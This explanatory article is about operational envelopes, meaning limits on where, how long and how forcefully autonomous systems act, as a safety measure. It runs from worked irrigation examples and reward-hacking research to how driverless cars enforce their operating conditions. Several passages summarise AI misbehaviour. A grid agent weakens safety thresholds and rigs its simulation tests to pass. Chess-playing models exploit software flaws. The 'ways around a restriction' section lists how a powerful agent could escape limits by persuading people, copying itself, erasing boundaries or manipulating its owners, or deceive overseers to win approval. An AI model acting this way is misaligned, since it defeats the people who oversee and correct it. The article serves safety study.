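# Limiting autonomous systems in space, time and scope as a safety measure

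## What does it mean to limit an autonomous system in space, time and scope?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that can make decisions without direct human control. Examples include driverless taxis, drones that plan their own routes, trading programs and AI agents that edit files on a company's servers. Whoever deploys such a system can limit where and in what conditions it operates, how long it runs before a person reviews it, and which actions it may take and how large they may be. Together, these limits form the system's operational envelope.

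Engineers mostly use envelopes to keep a machine out of conditions it handles badly, such as heavy snow for a self-driving car. The benefit of an envelope is less obvious when the machine handles its conditions well but pursues the wrong goal. The envelope doesn't change that goal, but it can limit the harm, depending on how people set and enforce it.

### Wrong goals and bad performance

Many autonomous systems choose actions using a learned policy, a rule produced by training rather than written by hand. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers write a reward function that scores what the system does, and training adjusts the policy until it scores well. But developers can seldom write down exactly what they want. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) makes it part of the notion of autonomy that people can define such systems' objectives only partially or implicitly. A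 human driver going from York to London fills in the unstated details on the way, and an autonomous system that replaces the driver has to do this instead.

Developers reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Suppose a farmer installs an irrigation controller. The farmer wants healthy crops, but the sensors in the ground measure moisture, so the developers reward the controller for good soil-moisture readings. The controller learns to flood the ground around the sensors, which produces excellent readings but wastes water and leaves most of the field dry.

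This controller has a misspecified objective, a goal that differs from what the designers want, so pursuing it well can do harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a proxy reward as misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. In an example from *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a drone rewarded for coverage hovers near users and drains its battery to a dangerous level, because its policy is trained on the reward that the developers implemented, not the one they intended. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats an older division of such mismatches into misweighting (the right quantities with the wrong weights), ontological errors (the wrong quantity for the concept) and scope errors (the right quantity, measured over too small a region or period). The irrigation controller has a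 scope error, because moisture is a sensible thing to measure but the sensors cover only a few square metres of each field.

Theorists call a proxy reward function hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this leaves open whether the policy that training produces is beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. The damage also depends on what the system can reach, which an envelope controls.

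A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is sound. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. This is called goal misgeneralisation. For someone setting limits, it belongs with the irrigation case because both are objective errors, meaning harm from a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. A competence error is harm from a system that has the right goal but perceives, predicts or acts badly. For example, an irrigation controller with a sound reward commits a competence error if it mistakes damp clay for dry soil and overwaters it.

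*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between harms from "misdirected competence" and harms from incompetence. The distinction matters, the paper argues, because the remedies can conflict. Greater capability reduces blunders but can make a misdirected system more dangerous. A better irrigation controller would read clay correctly, but if it had the bad reward, it would also find the trick with the sensors sooner. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) likewise treats mistakes as a problem that standard safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce, and reserves its main strategy for misuse and misalignment.

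Telling the two kinds of error apart from the outside is harder. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They usually ran language models at least 30 times on each question and split the error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. They interpreted bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal. Across the frontier models they tested, all from 2025, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, which is one reason to care about how long a system runs unattended. But their interpretation of bias seems too strong for machines with sensors. A robot whose laser scanner cannot detect a glass door will hit the door every time, even though there is nothing wrong with its goal.

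### Three kinds of limit

Limits on space cover the area where a system may operate and the conditions in that area. The University of York's *Defining operating scenarios* gives a simple example, a self-driving car whose operating environment is the city of York inside the outer ring road. A geofence is a geographic boundary that the system, or a device on it, enforces. Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat worked out geofences for a quarry with self-driving haulers in *Controlling interactions with other systems*. Some are fixed, like the one around the loading point, which only one hauler may enter at a time while the others queue. Others move, such as a capsule-shaped zone that surrounds a vehicle and widens when its brakes fail. Some fences operate only at certain hours. At the end of the day, for example, the haulers may move only towards the parking places.

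A limit on time can restrict the hours in which a system operates, the length of each run, or the interval before a person looks at what it has done. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, expect every specification to state when the system may operate and for how long. Their example is a robot that delivers small packages around an office for part of a normal working day. An irrigation controller can run all season and still be checked every six hours, which matters because the damage from a fault depends on how long it continues before somebody stops it.

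Authority limits restrict which actions a system may take, how large they may be or how often it may repeat them. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) contrasts a task requirement with a safety requirement for a driverless car. The task requirement is to get into the correct lane for the coming turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force a road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The safety requirement does not refer to the turn, so, if enforced, it would constrain a car with a bad goal as well as one that perceives the road poorly. More broadly, Khlaaf criticises AI developers for equating safety with a system doing what they intended, whereas safety engineers also ask what harm follows when a system meets its specification.

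### The operational design domain and the context of safe operation

An operational design domain (ODD) is the usual way to specify the conditions in an envelope. The term comes from the car industry, which has built detailed rules on it. The standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), is the operating conditions for which an automated driving system is specifically designed, including "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road or traffic. Actual usage is looser. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions, ranging from everything a car can meet on the road to the domain over which it can operate safely. Only the last of these implies that the car can handle everything in its ODD safely. The idea has also spread beyond cars. The European Union's aviation safety agency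 applies the term to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026). Khlaaf proposed extending it to general-purpose models, arguing that a model with no defined envelope has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risk tractably. She notes that aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs and have no standard procedure for vehicles in general.

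An ODD specifies little about what the system does inside its domain, so the context of safe operation adds this information. Osborne and Hawkins build it from a model of the operating domain (including hours, duration and prohibited zones), a list of what the system can do autonomously, and the scenarios that may arise as it does those things. Analysts have to consider these together, because they cannot judge how much a failed laser scanner on an airport shuttle matters without knowing which junctions and pedestrian crossings the shuttle will meet. In tests for the office robot, no single sensor detected a cardboard box, a five-castor chair and a transparent container in every kind of light. Osborne and Hawkins therefore add a reduced domain, in which a system may continue with restrictions, for instance at a lower speed when the light falls to 11 lux. They also want a margin around that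 threshold, so that passing clouds do not repeatedly switch the machine between normal and restricted operation. In later guidance from the same university, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) ask developers to argue separately that the system is safe within its context and that it stays safe when it leaves it.

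### Describing an envelope and enforcing it

A system can stray outside its envelope because an envelope can be merely a description. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, for example, derive a purely descriptive ODD from data already collected. A bell-shaped function centered on each recorded operating condition assigns high values to similar conditions, and the combined functions give any new condition a score between 0 and 1. Conditions that score above a threshold are inside the ODD, which shows where there is evidence about the system. An aircraft can still leave the ODD unless a monitor compares its present conditions with the ODD and some mechanism acts on the result.

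Rules for autonomous ships describe limits and recommend ways to enforce them. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), from the UN agency for shipping, uses "operational envelope" for a description of a ship's capabilities and limitations. Lloyd's Register's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* likewise treats the envelope as an operational design domain (ODD) plus the system's configurations, its changes of state and the division of tasks between people and machines. The MASS Code, which is not mandatory, also recommends that each autonomous system on board be able to detect whether it is within its ODD, and that a ship that leaves its envelope enter a fallback state, a safe condition that its designers defined in advance. If the fallback fails too, the crew or remote operators turn to contingency plans.

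The quarry's fixed geofence still restricts a hauler that has lost contact with the central server or received the wrong mission. This is useful against errors in the objective, because the fence works even if nobody knows whether the instructions were right. The evidence is modest, since Javed and colleagues tested their fences in a simulator, and the wrong missions came from communication faults. They did not train a policy that could score better by getting past the fence.

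### How the limits multiply

Enforced limits can reduce the amount of water the irrigation controller could waste. Suppose it runs 200 fields, can deliver 50 cubic metres of water an hour to each, and floods them for 24 hours before anyone notices. The most it can waste is 200 × 50 × 24 = 240,000 cubic metres. If the farm instead lets it run 5 fields, caps the flow at 20 cubic metres an hour per field and has a person check every 6 hours, the most it can waste is 5 × 20 × 6 = 600 cubic metres.

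| Limit | Loose | Tight | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields (space) | 200 | 5 | 40-fold |
| Cubic metres per hour per field (authority) | 50 | 20 | 2.5-fold |
| Hours before someone stops it (time) | 24 | 6 | 4-fold |
| Most water wasted, in cubic metres | 240,000 | 600 | 400-fold |

The 400-fold reduction is the product 40 × 2.5 × 4. No single limit comes near it, and the review interval and the flow cap look almost trivial on their own. The calculation doesn't depend on why the water is running, so it holds for both a bad reward and a broken valve. The ceiling is a much better forecast for the bad reward, though, because one learned policy floods every field at once. Valves tend to stick one at a time, and if 2 of the 200 stuck open for a day, the loss would be 2,400 cubic metres, a hundredth of the ceiling.

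The bound rests on four assumptions, and a real farm could break any of them.

This reasoning assumes that harms add up. If the five fields drain into a ditch that holds 500 cubic metres, the last 100 may do more damage than everything before them. Copies are a related problem. If forty farms each install the controller with the tight limits, it again runs on 200 fields, with the same flaw in all of them, and the joint ceiling is 24,000 cubic metres. A safety case for one machine can miss this, and the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues explicitly excludes the extra problems of several systems working together.

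The system's effects also have to stay inside the limits. An effect that continues outside the permitted area or period is a spillover. For example, if water carries fertiliser into a stream, closing the valves after six hours does not remove the fertiliser.

The limits must also be enforced by something the system can't change. A pipe too narrow to carry more than 20 cubic metres an hour enforces the flow cap, but if the cap is only a number in a settings file that the controller can rewrite, the controller could raise it.

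Finally, the reviewer has to notice the fault, which may be the hardest condition to meet when the objective is wrong. A reviewer who checks the soil-moisture readings will find them perfect, because the controller optimises those readings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends logging the real measures of a task separately from the training reward; here a water meter would be enough. If each six-hourly check has a one-in-four chance of catching the flood, the controller will run for 24 hours on average before anyone stops it. The expected waste is then 2,400 cubic metres, which cancels the fourfold gain from frequent review.

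The limits also differ in how much they burden the farmer. Limiting the system to 5 of the 200 fields leaves 195 for someone else to water. Checks every six hours take up a person's day and part of the night. The flow cap may be no burden if the crops never need more than 20 cubic metres an hour.

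## Why would limits contain the harm from a badly specified objective?

The farm's wasted water can't exceed 600 cubic metres, whatever the controller's goal is. One reason to run a controller even with a bad goal is that a flawed proxy is often a good guide at first. Raising the proxy brings benefits for a while, but does damage once the system has taken too much from whatever the proxy leaves out. A limit that stops the system in time keeps the benefits and avoids most of the damage. Formal models and some older experiments support this account, but they also show that the outcome depends heavily on where the limit is set.

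### A proxy that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that maximizes a proxy based on only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but the attributes compete for shared resources. The robot changes the world gradually until it can't raise the proxy any further.

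The robot lowers the attributes its objective omits because doing so frees resources to raise the ones it counts. It can keep raising its score this way as long as any omitted attribute is above its minimum. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

The person may barely care about the attribute that disappears, so this need not be a disaster. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two conditions together make the loss unbounded, meaning that the person's utility eventually falls below any given level. First, for every level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good form a compact set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness is also necessary for the guarantee. Without it, the robot can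 maximize some proxy while the person's utility keeps returning to a tolerable level.

Diminishing returns are the main way to meet the first condition. It holds if the utility added by each extra unit of resource spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero, provided that utilities and resource use add up across attributes and that increasing an attribute always takes a non-negligible amount of resources. Many things people value plausibly behave like this. The second condition is more of an idealisation, because most real quantities have a minimum, as the water a field receives can't fall below zero.

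Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy because the others are hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, total utility rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

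### Two fields and a cap

The irrigation controller is a smaller example that we can work out by hand. Suppose a farm has 100 units of water a day to divide between two fields, and only field A has sensors. Field A gets *a* units and field B gets *b*, with *a* + *b* = 100. The farmer's utility is ln *a* + ln *b*, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit of water helps a field less than the one before. The controller's proxy counts only *a*. Field A is getting 20 units when the farmer switches the controller on.

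| Water to field A | Water to field B | Farmer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (start) | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.78 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The proxy improves with every row. Up to 50 units the farmer's utility improves too, because field A was short of water, and anyone who tested the controller over this stretch would think the proxy was fine. Beyond 50 the trade starts to hurt. At 80 the farmer has lost the whole gain, and after 99 each tenfold cut in field B's water costs about another 2.3, without end. (Logarithms exist only for positive numbers, so field B's approach to zero plays the part of an attribute with no floor.)

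If a valve caps field A at 60 units, the controller goes to 60 and stays there, and the farmer ends up with 7.78, compared with 7.38 without the controller. A cap at 99 would leave the farmer with only 4.60. Any cap below 100 therefore limits the loss, but only a cap between 20 and 80 leaves the farmer better off than having no controller.

The right region also depends on what the proxy omits. Suppose field B's crop matters three times as much, so that utility is ln *a* + 3 ln *b*. The best split then gives field A 25 units, and the farmer is worse off than at the start once field A gets more than about 30. With the cap at 60, which was nearly ideal before, utility falls from 16.14 to 15.16. The farmer could not tell from field A's sensors which of these situations the farm is in.

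Still, choosing a cap takes less knowledge than writing down the right objective. With equal weights, any cap within a band 60 units wide will work. The farm can also use its own history, since a split it has used for years without trouble is a safer cap than one nobody has tried.

### Protecting what the proxy omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study a robot that cannot change the omitted attributes. If the designer builds the proxy from the person's true utility, with the omitted attributes fixed at their present values, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. On the farm, this would mean giving field B its own tank. The controller could then fully optimise field A's share without taking water from field B.

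A designer who forgot an attribute when writing the proxy will probably forget to protect it too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is difficult to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A geofence is a crude workaround because it protects everything outside the boundary, whether or not anyone thought to list it, as long as the robot's effects don't spill over. It doesn't protect omitted attributes inside the boundary.

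Their other remedy is regular review. At fixed intervals the person looks at the world and may change the proxy or switch the robot off. Review alone guarantees nothing, because before the first one the robot could destroy a vast amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a counted one. Without a further assumption, the only safe choice is to switch the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it takes from the omitted attributes only what it puts to use. Under that assumption, if the proxy counts the attributes that currently give the person the most utility per unit of resource, gains in the proxy are also gains in the person's utility within some region around the present state.

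The robot stays in that region if its top speed multiplied by the time between reviews is small enough, so limits on actions and limits on time are partly interchangeable. If the irrigation controller can shift at most 5 units a day, field A reaches 50 units after 6 days and 80 after 12. A farmer who checks every week will find field A at 55, close to the best split, but one who checks every month will find that field B has been dry for two weeks.

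However, real systems may be inefficient. The controller that floods the soil around its sensors wastes most of the water it takes. A speed limit still bounds how much it can waste between reviews, but the controller may produce no benefit to offset that waste.

### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, for a very capable system, writing an objective good enough to make limits unnecessary would take an impractical amount of information. They study what they call consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the system brought them about.

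They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline, the contemporary value, is the best expected result from behaviour that contains no information about the world or about what the designer wants. A robot with an untrained neural network, for example, will probably fall over and lie there, so this baseline is roughly the value of the world before anyone deploys AI. The lower baseline, the primordial value, is the best expected result from maximising an objective that has nothing to do with what people want. A robot that knows exactly how the world works will rearrange it to suit that objective, and the result will probably be terrible for people.

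On this definition, a useless system isn't a catastrophe, and causing one takes competence. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. But suppose a highly capable agent has to minimise outages and pass periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the code still passes, and the grid is at serious risk of a huge blackout. The designers could rule out this trick once they knew about it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

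Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designer's preferences that the objective must contain if the system is to avoid catastrophe:

bits needed ≥ (1 / *p*) × *D*

Here each outcome has some chance, averaged over the environments the agent might face, that a fully capable agent could bring it about, and *p* is the highest of these chances. *D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how far the safety threshold is from the primordial value, and it grows as unrelated objectives become more harmful. The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer has to choose the objective without knowing which outcomes will be possible. If each safe outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the objective has to pick out about a million of them before one is likely to be available.

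Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome for the software agent might take terabytes, and that the objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The conclusion depends heavily on such figures. If the threshold is 0.5, the primordial value (with its margin for variance) is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the theorem requires only 2.3 million bits, less than many digital photographs contain. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. That assumption is defensible if every possible stream of data counts as an outcome, since nearly all such streams are noise.

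The theorem also needs strong assumptions:

- The value of each outcome is statistically independent of the value of every other, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar ones.
- Which outcomes the system can reach has nothing to do with how good they are.
- The designer fixes the objective in advance, and the agent then maximises it with full knowledge of its environment.

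Marklund and colleagues relax the independence assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. They argue that 1/*p* stays just as large if the members of a group tend to be reachable or unreachable together. This seems doubtful for broad groups. A capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in which the grid stays up, and if all such outcomes were equally acceptable, 1/*p* would be close to 1.

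### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues then show that a constrained agent can be useful even if its objective contains very little information. The agent starts from the harmless, uninformed behaviours and shifts towards those with higher proxy scores, with a penalty for moving far. The optimisation pressure, λ, sets how strongly it shifts. The probability that the agent chooses a behaviour is proportional to that behaviour's starting probability multiplied by *e* to the power of λ times its proxy score. At λ = 0 the agent is harmless and useless, while at very high λ it behaves like the unconstrained agent that causes catastrophe.

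Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some λ above zero at which the agent does better than the contemporary value. They call this theorem Goldilocks' Law. It requires that the numbers of behaviours and outcomes are finite, and that some of the best uninformed behaviours turn out better than others in the real environment. In the proof, they shrink the true reward, add random noise and use the result as the proxy, then show that expected value rises as λ starts to increase from zero.

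This is an existence result. It doesn't give the size of the gain or the pressure at which more optimisation starts to hurt, and it doesn't guarantee that a proxy someone has actually written will help at any pressure. The irrigation proxy, for example, leaves out a field rather than adding noise to the farmer's true utility. It helped at first only because field A was short of water. If field A had started with 60 units, every step the controller took would have done harm.

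Strictly, a limit on area, time or actions is not a constraint on capability in this sense. Marklund and colleagues mention two practical constraints, penalties that keep a model close to an earlier version of itself and stopping its training early, and interpret both as limits on how much the agent learns about its environment. A geofence or a narrow pipe doesn't affect what a system has learned. The controller may know exactly how to flood all 200 fields and still be unable to do it. A six-hour review isn't the same as early stopping either, unless the controller is still learning while it runs. Marklund and colleagues leave open when a system that has stopped learning is safe.

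Their penalty is also soft, so a high enough proxy score can outweigh it. If two behaviours start out equally likely and one scores 10 points higher on the proxy, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at λ = 0.1 and about 22,000 to 1 at λ = 1. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a method by Laidlaw and colleagues that also uses a soft penalty, applied when an agent strays from the states and actions typical of a baseline policy. A high proxy score can't increase the amount of water a pipe can carry.

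Even so, the framework suggests why an operational envelope might work. The main theorem assumes that whether the system can reach an outcome is unrelated to how good that outcome is. Engineers deliberately make the two related by drawing the envelope so that every outcome inside it is tolerable. Under the farm's tight limits, even a controller with an arbitrary goal would leave the farm only slightly worse off than no controller. The small gap between these two baselines leaves little room for a catastrophe. The paper does not prove this extension of its reasoning, which also depends on the system staying inside the envelope.

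### Experiments with stronger optimisers

The best-known experiments on this subject are several years old and used small networks in simulators. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents to control traffic, set restrictions during an epidemic, give insulin to a diabetic patient and play the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxies for these tasks and varied the agents' optimisation power, mainly by changing the size of the network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some tasks they also varied how long the agents trained, how precisely they could act or how well they could observe their surroundings.

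For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, the fall came suddenly once the network reached a certain size, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. One of these cases involved cars merging onto a motorway. The designers wanted short commutes but used the average speed of all the cars as the proxy. Small networks merged their car by slowing the others slightly. Larger networks kept their car stopped on the slip road, which stranded its passengers but raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway could go faster.

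The test of action precision bears most directly on authority limits. Pan and colleagues rounded a car's acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. When they made the step smaller, giving the car finer control, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. This is modest support for authority limits, because it comes from one traffic task and because rounding is not a cap. A car with crude controls can still stop on a slip road. A rule that no car may wait there for more than a minute would prevent that failure, but somebody would have to foresee the failure to write the rule.

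The sudden drops make it risky to choose a limit by trial and error, because good results just below the turning point are a poor guide to results above it. A close match between proxy and true reward isn't reassuring either, because the two were positively correlated in most of the cases where agents exploited the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

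Four of the proxies, however, caused no drop in true reward over the range that Pan and colleagues tested. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more points.

If a city measures traffic speed only on its main roads, a controller can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto side streets. This kind of scope error is a reason to limit where a system can act to the area where somebody measures the results. However, a controller that governs only the main roads can still cause jams on the side streets that join them.

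Later research extends the pattern to language models. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the literature as finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers an explanation it calls the proxy compression hypothesis. A simple score compresses a complicated goal, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated argument might score equally well, and training favours whichever is easier to produce.

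More actions give an agent more opportunities to exploit a badly specified objective. According to *Proof-of-Use* (2025), AI agents that do research with search engines and web browsers can influence the sources that later determine their reward, which allows a form of reward hacking unavailable to agents without such tools. But harm doesn't always build up gradually with optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an exploit can be present from the beginning, and that what an algorithm finds depends on its search procedure and budget. Weaker training would not remove such an exploit, but a limit on actions would still bound the harm it does.

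### Finding the turning point

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that if harm begins at some level of optimisation, developers can't know that level in advance. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Maier and colleagues rely on recent mathematical results about extreme cases. Suppose an employer hires the people with the highest scores on a test. If exceptional talent is more common than exceptional cheating, raising the pass mark selects better people. But if a few candidates can cheat their way to any score, the highest scorers will mostly be cheats. More generally, optimising a proxy, such as the test score, keeps helping when extreme values are more common in the true goal than in the proxy's error. In less favourable cases, further optimisation becomes useless or harmful.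 Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of probability distributions.

A developer can't tell which case applies without knowing how the proxy's error behaves at the extremes. That would require a precise statement of the true goal, and a developer who had one wouldn't need a proxy. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers of general-purpose AI should limit optimisation on principle, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting the size of the model. They think the harmful case is a plausible default for such systems, because the error can grow in so many directions. Their argument for this default is weaker, because ignorance about the error doesn't make the harmful case likely, and nearly half of Pan and colleagues' proxies never reached a turning point in the tests.

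A farmer who has to choose a cap shares this ignorance, but doesn't need to understand optimisation to judge how much water field B can lose. Nobody can say how many training steps or parameters would lead to a ruined crop. This is a reason to directly limit what a system can do to the world, even if developers also limit its training.

### Ways around a restriction

All of this assumes that the limits hold. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, set out an argument that they will fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. They imagine a robot that seeks power but gives useful answers to hard questions, so its owners draw a chalk circle around it and order it to stay inside. The robot could persuade a person outside the circle to carry out its plans. It could build a helper from its own parts or copy its code onto a nearby computer, since the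 order didn't mention other machines. It could rub out the chalk, or damage its cameras so it no longer sees the line. Or it could find a method its owners never thought of, such as manipulating them into withdrawing the order. More generally, a restriction is part of the same world that the agent acts on, so the agent may be able to remove it or get around it.

Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether this would happen. Their argument depends heavily on assuming an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which they say may not be achievable. An irrigation controller that can only open and close valves, with no network connection, can't persuade anyone or copy itself elsewhere. If it also had an email account and a budget, even the narrow pipe would be a less secure limit, because the controller could hire a contractor to fit a wider one. How well a limit holds therefore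 depends on what else the system can do, and removing a system's unnecessary connections protects its other limits.

The bypass argument also applies much more to objective errors than to competence errors. In the two-field example, the proxy is still rising when the controller reaches the cap, so a policy that found a way past 60 units would score higher, and training would reinforce it if it ever succeeded. A stuck valve creates no such incentive to get past a limit. Maier and colleagues argue more generally that controls cut off some high-scoring behaviour, so strong optimisation favours resisting them. They cite an experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the game's software once they inferred that the engine was too strong. The experiment shows that models will exploit a flaw if there is one, but not that they can get past a well-built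 limit.

Regular review is open to the same objection. Marklund and colleagues suggest that designers keep updating an objective as they watch the system act, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do. But Kovarik and colleagues note that the updating process can itself become a target. A system that learns from continual human feedback may maximise people's long-run approval, which it could do by deceiving them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee holds only if the robot does not interfere with the person's ability to change its proxy.

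### The cost of holding a system back

A more practical objection is that a restrained system does less useful work. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* considers designs that optimise less strongly, such as satisficers, which take the first action whose value exceeds a threshold, and quantilisers, which pick at random from, say, the best tenth of actions. The company expects such designs to lose a lot of performance, because they weaken planning and execution everywhere, and doubts that they will be cost-effective. Designs with short planning horizons also do less useful work. As of 2025, developers had not tested most of these methods in frontier systems, so estimates of the loss relied largely on judgement.

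This objection is stronger against weak optimisation than against a cap. Suppose the irrigation controller is a quantiliser that ranks the 99 whole-number splits of the water by its proxy and picks one of the top ten at random. It gives field A between 90 and 99 units, and the farmer's average utility is 6.06, which is better than the 4.60 from the highest-scoring split but worse than leaving the water alone. The cap at 60 gives 7.78, and the controller can still optimise fully within it, for instance by choosing when to water so that less evaporates.

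The same Google DeepMind document is much more favourable to what it calls bounded autonomy, in which a system carries out well-defined tasks with a clearly limited set of resources. It accepts that having people issue the commands adds overhead, but argues that this loses little value, because tasks such as finding cures for diseases need expertise and rarely need full autonomy. It gives no measurements to support this judgement.

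The loss from a cap depends on how much value lies beyond it. If field B were fallow, the proxy would be right, and the cap at 60 would leave 40 units of water unused every day.

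## How do driverless cars stay within the conditions they were designed for?

Three numbers described the farm's limits, but a driverless taxi needs a far longer list because it meets rain, roadworks, cyclists and fire engines in combinations that nobody has tested. The manufacturer writes down the conditions it designed the car for. The car then has to recognise when it is about to leave those conditions and do something safe.

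### Writing down the conditions

The standard definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, a document from the engineering association SAE International. It defines an ODD as the conditions for which a driving system, or a single feature of one, is specifically designed. One car can therefore have several ODDs, such as a broad one for city streets and a narrow one for freeways. United Nations guidance also attaches the ODD to a feature, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*.

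J3016 also sorts cars into levels of automation. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, explains Levels 2 to 5. At Level 2 a person must watch the road the whole time. At Level 3 the person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car drives itself without supervision under certain conditions, and a Level 5 car would do so under all conditions. No Level 5 car exists yet, so every driverless car on the road has an ODD.

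ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023, supplies a vocabulary for describing one. It divides the conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects, which it calls dynamic elements. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions and tunnels, along with temporary roadworks. Environment covers weather, dust, smoke and light, and also connectivity. Moving objects are the other road users, together with the motion of the car itself. The table applies these classes to an imaginary robotaxi service. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.)

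| Class | Condition | Allowed | How the car checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | 150 square kilometres of mapped city | Position on a stored map |
| Scenery | Roads | Paved streets with limits up to 45 mph, no freeways | Stored map |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Single-lane closures marked with cones | Cameras, daily map updates |
| Environment | Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour | Forecasts, rain sensor, lidar |
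| Environment | Standing water | Puddles up to 5 cm deep | Cameras, lidar, flood warnings |
| Environment | Phone signal | Gaps of up to 30 seconds | Modem |
| Moving objects | Other road users | Normal traffic, no parades or crowds in the road | Cameras, lidar, radar |
| Moving objects | The car's own speed | Up to 45 mph, or 25 mph in rain | Wheel sensors |

A car can meet every condition in its operational design domain and still be in a situation it never encountered in testing, because the domain lists conditions separately, not in combination. If each of the eight conditions has three grades, such as dry, wet and pouring, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations, and a test fleet will never encounter some of them.

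### Enforcing them on the road

Enforcement begins when someone books a ride. The booking system can check that the pickup point and destination are in the service area, and the route planner can use a map that contains only permitted roads. During the trip, the car works out its position by comparing its sensor readings with the stored map, so it seldom crosses the boundary by accident. Geographic limits are the most dependable of the car's operating limits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the source of most of the evidence on driverless cars, relies on them heavily. Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. But the stored map doesn't show whether a road that was dry when it was mapped is now flooded.

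Weather and light change during a trip, so the car has to measure them. Rain scatters lidar pulses and shortens the distance at which the car can detect other vehicles. Standing water is harder to judge, because it can look like wet tarmac and a camera can't see how deep it is. The operator can also watch forecasts and flood warnings and call in the whole fleet before a storm arrives.

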